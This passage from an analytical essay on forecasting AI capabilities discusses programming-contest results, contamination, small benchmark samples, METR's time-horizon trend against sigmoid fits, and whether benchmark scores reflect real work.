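Contamination makes a good score likely even if a model has no insight. The table adds contamination and unreported failures to the ICPC example. In each row, the forecaster starts undecided.

| What the forecaster learns | Chance if the trend continues | Chance if models lack insight | Ratio | Confidence in the trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold-level score, no complications | 60% | 15% | 4.0 | 80% |
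| Gold-level score, with a 30% chance that the answers leaked | 71% | 39% | 1.8 | 64% |
| Gold-level score in at least one of four contests, failures unreported | 97% | 48% | 2.0 | 67% |

The second row assumes that a model with leaked answers has a 95% chance of success on either view. Even a modest risk of a leak then makes the result much weaker evidence. The third row assumes four independent contests. A company that enters all four and announces only its successes will probably have at least one to announce if the trend continues, and has almost an even chance of at least one if models lack insight.

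Contamination seems to be a smaller problem for newer models than it was for GPT-4, but it hasn't disappeared. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) compared three reasoning models' scores on contest math problems from before and after each model's training cutoff. All three did better on the older problems. The gap was largest for Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 14.4%, and less than half that for o3. Part of these gaps may reflect differences in difficulty between years.

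Companies can also choose which contests to enter. According to Understanding AI, OpenAI's models weren't good enough for AtCoder's algorithm division in 2025, and the company competed only in the heuristic division. Someone who looked only at its second place there would have overestimated the models' general standing. But OpenAI also published its mediocre score from the 2024 IOI, so its published results aren't all successes.

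### How much came from computing power and special training

OpenAI's results from the 2024 IOI show how much a score depends on the number of attempts. The o1-ioi model scored 213 points with 50 submissions per problem, which a selection method chose from its candidates. Picking the 50 at random would have scored 156 on average. With 10,000 submissions per problem, the same model would have scored 362, enough for gold.

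Ficek and colleagues' tests on the 2025 IOI problems let us separate this effect from the effect of special training. They collected 22,000 contest problems and trained two models on worked solutions. They then used a procedure that generates up to 200 programs per problem, submits ten, and uses the scores to guide another round, for up to five rounds. The gold threshold was 438.3 points.

| Points out of 600, IOI 2025 | Small model | Large model |
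|---|---|---|
| Before contest training, one program | 130 | 273 |
| After contest training, one program | 291 | 304 |
| After contest training, five rounds of submissions | 468 | 502 |

Contest training more than doubled the small model's score but added only 31 points to the large model's, while repeated attempts with feedback added 198. The large model's success therefore came much more from repeated attempts than from special preparation, although Ficek and colleagues prepared it further before the 2026 contest.

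This kind of search needs a verifiable task, one whose result a computer can check with little computation. The IOI's judging system reports which parts of a problem each submission has solved, and human contestants get the same information. Without such a check, a correct program among a thousand candidates is of little use, because nobody knows which one it is.

Models still look weaker when they get only one attempt. *How Prompt Style Affects AI Accuracy and Speed in Competitive Programming* (2026) gave GPT-5.5 one try at each of several IOI tasks, at medium reasoning effort. The model scored below the average contestant on all but one task. The contestants had five hours for three tasks and up to 50 submissions on each, so this comparison is unfair to the model instead.

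Whether heavy use of computing makes a result less surprising depends on the claim being tested. A correct solution refutes the claim that no AI can solve such problems, however much computing it took. But the amount of computing matters a great deal when forecasting how soon ordinary users will have the ability. During the 2026 contest, Nvidia's team used up to 760 of the company's advanced chips and generated up to 1,800 candidate solutions per problem.

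The 1,800 candidates are far fewer than AlphaCode's million, but they were much longer because each included the model's reasoning. In tests on the 2025 problems, they averaged about 84,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, for a total of about 150 million. A million AlphaCode programs of 20 lines, at perhaps ten tokens a line, come to about 200 million. By this rough estimate, the amount of text per problem has hardly changed in four years, while the results have gone from average to better than the best human. The price of a token depends on the model and the chips, so this estimate doesn't show how the cost per problem has changed.

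Some of the other successes were cheap. Sakana AI, a Japanese company, spent about $1,300 on computing to win a regular four-hour AtCoder heuristic contest against 804 people. The smaller of Nvidia's two models, which passed the 2025 gold threshold, uses only 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters at a time. A forecaster who dismissed the first gold-level scores as too expensive to matter would have had to reconsider about a year later.

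### Five problems out of fifteen

GPT-5.2's 33% on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro sounds like a measurement, but the set contained only 15 problems and the model solved five. A different 15 problems of the same difficulty could easily have produced another score. To find the range of success rates that fit the result, one can look for every rate p that satisfies:

|5/15 − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/15)

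If p were the model's true rate, chance would produce a gap no larger than the right-hand side in 95% of cases. The solutions run from about 15% to 58%. A true rate of 15% would mean that GPT-5.2 occasionally solves a very hard problem, while 58% would mean that it solves most of them.

A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's post wrote that the four best earlier models had each solved one problem, and that together they had solved three different ones. By that count, GPT-5.2 added only two problems to what AI could already solve. The commenter concluded that overall progress was smaller than the jump in the score suggests.

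The point is good, but the comparison is unfair to GPT-5.2, because it sets a single model against four that together had four chances at each problem. It is fairer to compare one solved problem with five, and even that difference could be luck. If two equally good models solved six problems between them in 30 attempts, one or the other would solve at least five of the six about 17% of the time.

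The result is still evidence. Five out of 15 is about four times as likely if the true rate is 40% as if it is 15%. That is the same ratio as in the ICPC example, so an undecided forecaster should become about 80% confident in the higher rate. But it would be a mistake to treat 33% as a precise point on a curve.

Small samples are more misleading when they are used to measure the state of the art, because it is always the highest score. A model whose true rate is 15% has only a 6% chance of solving five or more of 15 problems. If ten such models take the test and their luck is independent, there is a 47% chance that at least one will. Models tend to succeed on similar problems, which lowers that figure, but a record on a short test will still usually overstate the system's ability. Later scores can't correct an inflated record. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that its question about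 the best score will resolve to at least 33%, even if models do worse on later sets.

### Why new benchmarks produce surprises

Researchers want a new benchmark to distinguish between the best systems, so they often build it from tasks that current models fail. ARC Prize does this openly. Roberts and colleagues describe a more automatic version called adversarial filtering, in which researchers run a group of models over a dataset to separate the hard questions from the easy ones. This selection makes later gains look more dramatic.

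The first involves luck. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions. It always gets 860 right, always gets 60 wrong, and has an even chance on each of the other 80. It will fail about 100 questions, made up of the 60 it always gets wrong and about 40 on which it was unlucky. A researcher who makes a benchmark from those failures can report that the model scores 0%. But if the same model takes the new test, it will get about 20% right without having improved. A different model that is no better overall may score even higher, because it fails on different questions.

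The other effect comes from where the test sits on the scale, and it would occur even without luck. Take a set of problems that all have a Codeforces rating of 3000, and a series of models whose ratings rise by 600 points each time:

| Model's rating | Share of problems solved |
|---|---|
| 2100 | 0.6% |
| 2700 | 15% |
| 3300 | 85% |

The models improve by the same amount each time, but someone who sees only the scores would report no ability, then a promising start, then a sudden breakthrough. A benchmark made from problems that current models fail almost always begins at the bottom of this table. A forecaster should expect scores on a new benchmark to rise quickly from near zero to high if progress continues at the same rate, and shouldn't take that fast rise as a sign that progress has accelerated.

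LiveCodeBench Pro is a partial exception. Zheng and colleagues defined its hard problems by how people do on them, so the definition did not guarantee that models would score zero. But the ratings of three leading models fell sharply in the most recent contests, with o4-mini-high's dropping from above 2300 to about 1900. Zheng and colleagues suggest that organisers may have begun to choose problems that exploit the models' weaknesses, to stop contestants from cheating with AI. If so, contest results from that period understate how fast the models were improving.

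### Which doubts the live contests removed

Contamination is no longer a plausible explanation for the main results. The organisers had written new problems, and Willison reports that OpenAI's models at the ICPC could run code but had no internet access. Minaiev said the same of the system at AtCoder. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that memorisation is a matter of degree, since a model may have seen problems similar to a new one. But human finalists also prepare with thousands of old problems, and none of them solved problem C or E.

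The AtCoder algorithm final also directly tested Zheng and colleagues' explanation that high scores came from precise coding rather than insight. Dębiak described the final's problems as extremely heavy on thinking and relatively easy to implement, so a model that coded precisely but lacked insight should have failed. OpenAI's system got a perfect score, after hours of failed attempts on the hardest two problems. The explanation may well have been right about the models of early 2025, but it didn't identify a lasting limit.

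At AtCoder, selective reporting is a smaller worry too. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* (2026) announced the match in advance and offered an extra 600,000 yen to anyone who could win the contest and beat the AI. If OpenAI had lost, the loss would have been public, as it was the year before. OpenAI sponsored the event, but the organisers chose a problem that favoured people, which suggests they weren't trying to help the company.

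Nvidia's result is less secure. The IOI did not supervise the run or include it in the official rankings, so outsiders have to trust the team's account of the conditions. Ficek and colleagues also ran a standard version of their system five times after the contest, and its scores ranged from 495.0 to 545.8. The average was well above Xu's 498.27, but the worst run scored about three points below it. Outsiders also know little about the systems at the ICPC finals. The ICPC confirmed that Google's solutions were correct but did not check the model or the process that produced them.

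None of the contests equalized computing power between people and machines. Ficek and colleagues say their result compares whole systems under the same time and submission limits, but not with equal resources. Minaiev described OpenAI's system at AtCoder as a model with a small program around it that increases the computing power it uses. It is still unclear how well a single attempt using little computing power would have done in these finals.

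Davis's second caution about AlphaCode also still applies to these contests. Every problem came with a complete specification and an automatic judge, so even a perfect score at AtCoder is very weak evidence about work that has neither.

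## Whether a short run of data can show the shape of the curve

A contest result can favour one hypothesis over another, but forecasting what AI will do in three years also requires fitting a curve to many results and extending it. The best-known example is METR's chart of time horizons. People who study it disagree about whether it shows steady exponential growth, faster-than-exponential growth, or the lower half of a sigmoid, and they have data from only about fifteen leading models.

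### METR's straight line

Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each leading model's 50% time horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line. A straight line on that scale means a constant doubling time, which they estimated at 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The R² varied with the details of the analysis but was at least 0.96.

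The team's first data covered only models from 2023 and 2024, and the error bars were very wide. The 2024 models alone gave a doubling time of about three months. So the team wrote 66 tasks that take people between one and 30 seconds, which let them measure GPT-2 and GPT-3 and extend the chart back to 2019. The six-year line has nearly the same slope as one fitted to longer tasks and models from 2023 onwards. The later line gives a doubling time of 172 days, and the difference is within the margin of error.

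The slope of the chart is more reliable than any single point on it. Tasks that take people equally long vary widely in difficulty for AI, so an easy set of tasks raises every model's horizon but leaves the slope mostly unchanged. The slope also matters far more in a long forecast. Kwa and colleagues use the example of o1, which had a horizon of 39 minutes. With a doubling time of 218 days, AI would reach a horizon of one working month (167 hours) 4.8 years after o1's release. That date would be delayed by 0.6 years if o1's true horizon were half as long, but by 4.8 years if the doubling time were twice as long.

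These calculations assume that the line stays straight. Kwa and colleagues also tried a straight line in hours and a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date, but both fit poorly. They left out more complicated curves because, with only 12 leading models, these would probably fit noise. They wrote that the start of a sigmoid looks so much like an exponential that, without signs of levelling off, it is "essentially impossible to predict when or if it will plateau". They thought most of the uncertainty in their forecast came from possible changes in the trend and from doubts about whether it applies to real work.

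### The Wharton reply

In February 2026 a team at the University of Pennsylvania, mostly from its Wharton School, tried the shape that METR had left out. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, used METR's data on 15 models that were state of the art when they came out, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. They fitted this curve:

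h = γ × sigmoid(δ₁ × release date + δ₂)

Here h is the time horizon, γ is the ceiling, δ₁ sets how steeply the curve rises, and δ₂ shifts it earlier or later. The estimated inflection point, after which growth slows, was 6 June 2025, eight months before publication.

A sigmoid reaches exactly half its ceiling at its inflection point. The best models of June 2025 had horizons of a little under two hours, so this curve levels off at no more than about four hours.

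Ge and colleagues say METR had already fitted a sigmoid and found an inflection point far in the future. This seems to be a misreading. The appendix they cite, from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the earlier version of METR's paper, gives no inflection date and makes the same remark that a plateau is impossible to predict. Neither team thought the data could rule out a plateau, so they disagreed less than the reply suggests.

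Ge and colleagues make two claims of very different strength in their reply. They say they aim to "highlight the fragility of existing forecasts of exponential growth", call continued exponential improvement plausible, and decline to offer a rigorous forecast of their own. But they also write in the abstract that "the data does not support exponential growth", and in the conclusion they describe progress as plateauing or possibly linear. The forecasts could easily be fragile even if growth is not slowing.

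### Minutes or logarithms

In the reply, the mean squared error is 27.37 for the sigmoid and 339.93 for METR's exponential. The sigmoid therefore typically misses by about 5 minutes and the exponential by about 18.

Ge and colleagues themselves warn that the comparison isn't fair. They fitted the sigmoid by minimising squared errors in the horizon itself, while METR fitted its exponential by minimising squared errors in the logarithm of the horizon. Scoring both curves by squared errors in the horizon therefore favours the sigmoid. The sigmoid also has three adjustable parameters to the exponential's two, and the test uses the same 15 models that the curves were fitted to.

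Fitting the curve to minutes or to logarithms also affects which models influence the fit most. Suppose one curve puts GPT-2's horizon at 20 seconds instead of two, and another puts GPT-5's at 151 minutes instead of 137. The GPT-5 error is larger in minutes (14 minutes against 18 seconds), but the GPT-2 error is larger in logarithms, because it is off by a factor of ten rather than by 10%.

| Miss | Squared error in minutes | Squared error in logarithms |
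|---|---|---|
| GPT-2: 20 seconds instead of 2 | 0.09 | 5.3 |
| GPT-5: 151 minutes instead of 137 | 196 | 0.009 |

When error is measured in minutes, the small percentage error on GPT-5 counts about 2,000 times as much as the huge one on GPT-2. A curve fitted this way depends almost entirely on the last few models. Putting GPT-4's horizon at zero instead of four minutes would raise the mean squared error over 15 models by only about 1. The curve can therefore fit most of METR's six years badly and follow the period since September 2024, when the horizon in minutes rose almost linearly.

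Logarithms suit these data better because the measurement errors are roughly proportional to the horizon. In a January note on the limits of the method, Thomas Kwa of METR (2026) put the errors at a factor of about two in each direction for most models. That means an error of a second or two for GPT-2 and an hour or two for GPT-5. Using logarithms doesn't require assuming exponential growth, since a sigmoid can be plotted on the same scale as a line that gradually flattens.

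### What the next models scored

METR already had a result above the four-hour ceiling when the reply came out. Kwa's note, published 18 days earlier, gives a horizon of four hours and 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which is not among the 15 models. The 95% interval ran from one hour and 49 minutes to 20 hours and 25 minutes, too wide for this result to settle much on its own.

Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026, with a horizon of just under 12 hours. METR had changed its tasks in January, which raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%. The table therefore starts from the higher figure, about three and a half hours, and raises the sigmoid's ceiling by the same percentage.

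| Forecast for February 2026 | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| Ceiling of the fitted sigmoid | about 6 hours at most |
| Doubling every 207 days since GPT-5 | 6.5 hours |
| Doubling every 89 days since GPT-5 | 14.6 hours |
| Measured for Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours |

METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours and includes all three forecasts, but the result is still evidence against the sigmoid. Much of the error comes from the choice of tasks and affects all models in the same direction, so comparisons between models are more precise than the interval for any one model. Opus 4.6's estimated horizon is twice the sigmoid's ceiling, and it came three months after the last model in the fit, so a ceiling at that level is very unlikely.

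In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Alexander puts the Wharton team in a mock hall of fame. That is fair criticism of their curve, but it is hard on the team, who said they weren't making a forecast. Their warning about fragility held up better than their sigmoid. METR's original seven-month line was also too low for Opus 4.6, by nearly half.

### How long an exponential and a sigmoid stay together

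A sigmoid that failed because its ceiling was too low doesn't count against sigmoids with higher ceilings. Suppose something has been growing exponentially and has now reached a value of 1. A sigmoid with the same early growth has this value:

sigmoid = exponential / (1 + exponential / ceiling)

While the exponential is small compared with the ceiling, the bracket is close to 1 and the two curves almost coincide.

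| Doublings from now | Exponential | Sigmoid with ceiling 10 | Sigmoid with ceiling 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.7 | 1.96 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.9 | 3.8 |
| 3 | 8 | 4.4 | 7.4 |
| 5 | 32 | 7.6 | 24 |

The exponential currently differs from the lower sigmoid by 9% and from the higher one by 1%. METR's measurement of Opus 4.6 is too imprecise to detect either difference, since the top of its interval is more than 12 times the bottom. After three more doublings, which would take 21 months at METR's original pace, the exponential would be only 1.8 times the lower sigmoid and 1.08 times the higher one, so a single measurement that imprecise still couldn't separate them.

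The formula also explains why an inflection point is so hard to spot. The sigmoid reaches its inflection point at half its ceiling, when the exponential equals the ceiling, so the sigmoid is then exactly half the exponential. The error on one model's time horizon is usually about a factor of two, so growth could pass its inflection point and the next model's result would still be compatible with no slowdown.

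A high R² doesn't show that growth is exponential rather than sigmoid. A straight line fits the logarithms of twelve perfectly accurate readings from the sigmoid with a ceiling of 10 with an R² of 0.998, better than METR's. Those readings are one doubling time apart, and the last is three doubling times from now, when the curve has reached 44% of its ceiling and is about to pass its inflection point. R² measures how much of the variation a line accounts for, and when a quantity has grown a thousandfold, almost any rising line accounts for most of it.

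Ho and colleagues were similarly suspicious of their finding that FrontierMath scores alone predicted the logarithm of the time horizon with an R² of 0.97, higher than the 0.85 for their combined index. Only about ten models had both measurements, and the researchers warned that high correlations are much easier to get from so few points.

### Four shapes for the same record

Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, avoided the mismatch in the Wharton reply. He modelled success and failure on METR's individual tasks, with AI ability following one of four shapes over time. A straight line means a constant doubling time, a quadratic and a power law allow faster growth, and a saturating curve levels off. All four fitted about equally well but gave very different dates for reaching a 50% time horizon of one month.

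| Shape of ability over time | Average date for a one-month horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | March 2028 to May 2029 |
| Power law | January 2028 | May 2027 to January 2029 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | March 2027 to October 2028 |
| Saturating | almost never | |

Moss points out that the intervals are too narrow because he treated the human times as exact. They also apply only if the chosen shape is correct. He also tried a fifth shape, in which ability becomes infinite at a finite date, but his estimate of that date hardly moved from his starting assumption because the data contained almost no information about it.

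A METR researcher replied that Moss had used only the newer measurements, and that some of the shapes probably wouldn't fit the record back to 2019. Moss added the older models and got much the same result. However, the longer record had a visible kink around mid-2024 that no single smooth curve fit well. More history can therefore make it harder to choose between curves if the process that produced the early data has since changed.

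### S-curves that follow one another

The Wharton team's second model tries to explain such a change. It divides an AI model's performance into base ability, which comes from size and training data, and reasoning, which OpenAI introduced with o1-preview in September 2024. The two multiply:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

The bracket equals 1 for a model without reasoning. In the main version, base ability and reasoning each follow a sigmoid. The fit puts the inflection point for base ability at 21 November 2024 and the one for reasoning at 6 June 2026, which was then four months away. The projection stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, then levels off.

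Ge and colleagues support this with a theorem about the product of several sigmoids whose inflection points are evenly spaced in time. Each sigmoid grows by a factor of e (about 2.7) per unit of time well before its inflection point and is nearly constant well after it. With k sigmoids, the product therefore grows by a factor of e^k per unit of time at first, and this growth factor is divided by e each time another sigmoid levels off. They prove that after the last inflection point, the product is at least a quarter of its ceiling, so it can at most quadruple.

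Here is the growth rate for four sigmoids with inflection points at times 4, 8, 12 and 16:

| Time | Sigmoids still before their inflection point | Growth per unit of time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 54-fold |
| 6 | 3 | 20-fold |
| 10 | 2 | 7.4-fold |
| 14 | 1 | 2.7-fold |
| 18 | 0 | 1.1-fold |

Someone who saw only a short stretch of this history, with the usual measurement errors, could easily mistake it for a plain exponential. Over the full history, growth slows in steps because all four sigmoids are present from the start and no new ones replace them as they level off. METR's line has become steeper since 2024, so the theorem alone doesn't describe it.

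The fitted model comes closer, because in it reasoning adds nothing until the first reasoning models appear. Suppose a breakthrough of that kind arrives every two years, and each one eventually multiplies time horizons by ten. Time horizons will then grow tenfold every two years for as long as breakthroughs keep coming, with small ripples around a straight line on a log scale. The curve will flatten soon after the last breakthrough, and nobody could have predicted that from the earlier data.

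This is the most useful idea in the reply because it replaces a question about curves with one about how often researchers make discoveries as large as reasoning. Ge and colleagues leave the answer to people who know the field. Anyone else has only crude defaults such as Lindy's law.

The numerical support for the second model is weaker. Ge and colleagues report a mean squared error of 203.69 when both abilities follow sigmoids and 2,874.67 when both follow exponentials, and they conclude that sigmoid growth is more plausible. But the version with two exponentials becomes a single exponential like METR's if γ₂ is close to zero, so it could have done about as well as METR's, which scored 339.93 on the same error measure. Its error was more than eight times larger because Ge and colleagues fitted it to results on individual tasks and then measured its error on something else. The difference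 between the sigmoid and exponential errors is therefore poor evidence about the shape of progress.

METR's series ended in May 2026, so it can't show whether growth levelled off that summer. But the closely related Epoch Capabilities Index was still rising in November, which would be hard to explain if AI had plateaued in July.

### Measurement error at the top of the range

If the curve bends, the bend will appear first in the newest models, whose time horizons are the least certain. METR has only about 230 tasks, ranging from one second to more than 20 hours, and none takes people longer than 30 hours. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. But a statistician who works with METR, replying to Moss, recalled that people had completed only about five of the 30 longest tasks under timed conditions, so the lengths of the others are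 estimates.

The shortage of tasks began earlier, at shorter time horizons. *How to game the METR plot*, a post from December 2025, complained that the best models of that year had horizons between one and four hours, a range in which METR had only 14 tasks. One reader granted that the current measurements were noisy and easy to game, but said that six years of data and similar trends on other tests still supported exponential growth. That is a good defence of the average slope, but it doesn't show whether the slope has recently changed.

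The estimate for Opus 4.6 depends heavily on the analysis. METR first put the model's time horizon at about 14.5 hours, with an interval of six to 98 hours, according to AIgazine's *Claude Opus 4.6 Sets New AI Task Time Horizon Record*. In March, METR corrected a modeling mistake that had made the fitted curves too shallow and so inflated recent results. It then tried other reasonable choices in the analysis.

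| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| First published figure | about 14.5 hours |
| After the correction | 12 hours |
| Counting no task as longer than eight hours | 10 to 11 hours |
| Adjusting for errors in task lengths | about 8 hours, very uncertain |
| Using only the private tasks | 7.2 hours |

The last row is the most worrying. METR has published about 15% of its tasks, and leaving those out barely changes most models' 50% horizons but cuts Opus 4.6's by 40%, almost entirely because of a few machine-learning research tasks. Opus 4.5 failed one of these tasks every time, and Opus 4.6 succeeded every time. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR thinks the scores are legitimate. Even so, those few tasks largely determine whether the newest point is close to the 6.5 hours expected from seven-month doubling or far above it.

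Errors like these have little effect on a long-run average. At a doubling time of 89 days, the difference between 12 hours and 7.2 equals about two months of progress. They matter much more for the shape of the curve, because they don't affect all models equally. The newest models' horizons depend mainly on the longest tasks, so an error in the lengths of those tasks bends the end of the curve. METR suspects that it has overestimated the lengths of most of its longest tasks, since the most extreme values in noisy data are usually exaggerated. Kwa's note cites a warning from his colleague Tom Cunningham that a systematic error in these lengths could have led METR to misjudge how much progress accelerated in 2025.

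Running the same tasks more often wouldn't solve the problem. Nguyen and Fithian found that a model's repeated attempts at a task all succeeded or all failed 83% of the time, whereas METR's method would predict about 60% if the attempts were independent. An eighth attempt at a task therefore adds little information to the first seven, and only new tasks would add much.

New, longer tasks could also distort the curve. Nguyen and Fithian think difficulty could rise unevenly among tasks longer than a day, barely increasing over some stretches, as they found between two and 30 minutes, and climbing steeply over others. A small gain in ability would produce a leap in the time horizon where difficulty is nearly flat, and steady gains would look like a plateau where it climbs steeply. They don't dispute METR's finding of exponential growth so far, but they show that a bend in the curve could come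 from the tasks as well as from the models.

A member of METR, replying to the LessWrong critique *You're gonna need a bigger boat*, conceded that the true horizon of Opus 4.6 was already beyond what METR's present tasks could measure accurately. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, follows METR's rule of leaving out models with horizons above 16 hours when fitting a trend. That is sensible for estimating a slope, but it removes the models that would show whether the slope is changing. When METR reported a speed-up at Anthropic in November 2026, it had to rely on other evidence.

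### Testing curves on models they haven't seen

A flexible curve can always fit past data well, even when its forecast is absurd. Suppose five models, released at equal intervals, have time horizons of 1, 2.3, 3.7, 8.6 and 16 minutes, which is roughly a doubling each time. A straight line through the logarithms misses most of them slightly and predicts 32 minutes for the next model. A fourth-degree polynomial through the same logarithms fits all five exactly but predicts four minutes.

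Forecasters can test a curve by fitting it to only the earlier data and checking how well it predicts the later data. Epoch AI did this in April 2026 for four measures of ability: its own capabilities index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and one built from WeirdML, a set of machine-learning programming problems. It fitted eight curves to each. The simplest was a single straight line. One used separate lines for reasoning models and other models, one allowed the line to change slope once, and the remaining five curved upwards at different rates.

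Epoch AI's method, expanding-window cross-validation, imitates a forecaster who updates as new models come out:

1. Fit each curve to the earliest models only, with at least four or five data points.
2. Predict the scores of later models and record the errors, mainly for the next six months.
3. Add one more model to the fitted data and repeat.

The researchers repeated the analysis with the data prepared in different ways, because frequent releases can look like faster progress. They also removed individual models or short periods to check whether the ranking of the curves depended on them.

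On three of the four measures, Epoch AI found strong evidence that progress had accelerated rather than followed a single straight line. Separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best across those three. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. But several of the upward curves predicted nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not give a precise growth rate.

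WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted its results best. Models get only five attempts to submit working code for each problem and can't use outside tools, unlike the conditions that companies have recently trained them for. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, too little to detect a change reliably. The other three measures consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so the acceleration may be narrower than its appearance in three of the four measures suggests.

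This is much better evidence than the Wharton comparison, because a curve that bends in the wrong place gets a bad score. But it doesn't test the Wharton hypothesis, because Epoch AI didn't include a sigmoid. None of the eight curves levels off, and the five smooth ones can only bend upwards. The line with one break could have fitted a slowdown, but it didn't score best on any measure.

The test also relies on some hindsight. Epoch AI hid the later scores from each curve, but it chose the curves in 2026, when those scores were already known. The first fits to METR's data stop in January 2024, eight months before the first reasoning model, and no forecaster at that date would have known to draw a second line for reasoning models. *The Customer Is the Builder* describes a simpler check of the same kind, which fits the trend to models from before coding agents took off and compares it with later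 models. It warns that even a good result "cannot validate the future path".

### Too few generations

The period from January 2024 to April 2026 fits only four separate six-month forecasts, and fewer on the other three measures, whose tests start later. Adding one model at a time produces many more scores, but they overlap heavily. The measures also overlap, since they cover many of the same models and the same turning point. If reasoning caused the acceleration, all three positive results reflect a single event, which isn't enough to show how often such events happen.

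Six months of data is also too short to show a distant ceiling. At METR's original pace, six months covers less than one doubling, and even after a full doubling the sigmoid with a ceiling of 100 is only 2% below the exponential. The gap becomes very large over several years, but testing for it would require scores that don't exist yet. A forecaster can therefore have good evidence for the next doubling or two but very little for the sixth.

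Forecasters know just as little about growth faster than exponential. An AI that could do every task people can do, however long, would have an infinite time horizon. If researchers ever build one, the curve must at some point rise faster than any exponential. The AI Futures model includes a number for how much easier or harder each doubling is than the one before. According to Kwa, changing that number alone can move the predicted arrival of an AI that automates coding from 2028 to 2050, and there is little data for estimating it.

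## Whether benchmark gains carry over to real work

A forecaster who knew the exact shape of METR's curve would still have to determine what it means for people's jobs. In 2022 sceptics such as Marcus suggested that progress might soon slow. By 2026 many sceptics accepted that test scores would keep rising but denied that the scores measured how useful AI is. Epoch AI, reviewing a forecasting survey, quotes a version of this view from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who thinks models become more impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but more useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict.

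Two people can therefore agree about next year's scores and still disagree by decades about when AI will do most jobs. Epoch AI gives the example of Erdil and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI soon automates its own development. They differ crucially in how far they treat rising scores as progress towards human-level AI.

METR's chart is central to this dispute because people use it to argue about far more than software. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, people who share the chart often imply that AI may soon replace a large share of the world's knowledge workers.

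### What a test has in common with a job

Construct validity is the extent to which a test measures what people take it to measure. A written driving test is a valid measure of whether someone knows the rules of the road, but even an accurate score on it is a poor measure of whether they can drive.

METR designed the time horizon to address this problem. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* says that the real-world meaning of benchmark scores is unclear, and proposes human working time as a more meaningful unit. But the chart only describes METR's own tasks. Anyone who reads an eight-hour horizon as "AI can do a day's work" is also assuming that tasks which take people longer are harder for AI, and that METR's tasks resemble the work people do.

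Nguyen and Fithian found that the assumption about task length holds only in part, and they recommend reading time horizons alongside plots that show where it fails.

Benchmark tasks may not resemble real work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) note in *We tried to automate Epoch* that researchers often design benchmarks to compare new models with old ones rather than with people. Benchmarks also tend to contain only work that is easy to grade, and companies sometimes train models for a particular test. Epoch AI describes the tasks in RE-Bench, a METR benchmark of machine-learning problems, as very "clean", meaning that feedback is quick and few things happen at once. Real AI research can involve millions of lines of code. Even on SWE-bench, which is built from real bugs, human maintainers rejected about half of the AI-written fixes that had passed the automatic tests, because of poor code quality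 or broken conventions.

Ease of grading matters most for a forecast because it affects both how fast AI improves and how well it scores. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. This works well for code that must pass tests and mathematics problems with known answers, but badly for choosing a research direction, because no program can score the choice and the results may take months to arrive.

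Benchmarks need the same kind of scoring program that companies use to train AI, so most benchmark tasks are of a kind that companies can train on, even if no company has seen the questions. A forecaster who estimates the rate of progress from benchmarks is therefore measuring it on the tasks where AI should improve fastest.

### METR's update of November 2026

METR tried to deal with both problems in an update that Kinniment and colleagues published on 20 November 2026. They added tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and some open-ended tasks that no program can score.

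Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months (110 days), or growing tenfold a year. That doubling time is longer than the 89 days METR estimated in January and close to its earlier estimate of 109 days. Growth has therefore stayed exponential, but its measured rate still depends on which tasks are in the set.

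The "working week" is also less certain than it sounds. Few people will spend a week on a test task so that METR can time them, so most of the human times in the new set are estimates, as they already were for the longest tasks in the old one.

The models did worse on the open-ended tasks. In one, METR asked them to design new AI evaluations that its researchers could use, and its staff scored the designs. The staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. In another, the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

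METR rated recent models such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas a year earlier it had rated models "clearly below the bar". Apparently, a design can meet METR's bar without being one a researcher wants to use.

These results are good evidence that AI is weaker at judgement than at coding, but they can't show whether it is also improving more slowly. There are few tasks that test judgement, and a move from "clearly below" to "borderline above" can't be converted into a doubling time. The scores also depend on the judgement of METR's staff, and another organisation's staff might apply a different standard. METR's Matt Putz told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify". Sayash Kapoor, who had questioned GPT-4's exam results in 2023, welcomed the more creative evaluations and was not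 surprised that models fell short.

METR makes the same distinction when it assesses single models. In September it examined Claude Mythos 5.2 before the model's release and called it a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 "on verifiable tasks" (METR, 2026). METR based this judgement mainly on one task, training a small language model as fast as possible, and on information from Anthropic. It thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research, but was uncertain about this.

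### Naam's comparison with internal data

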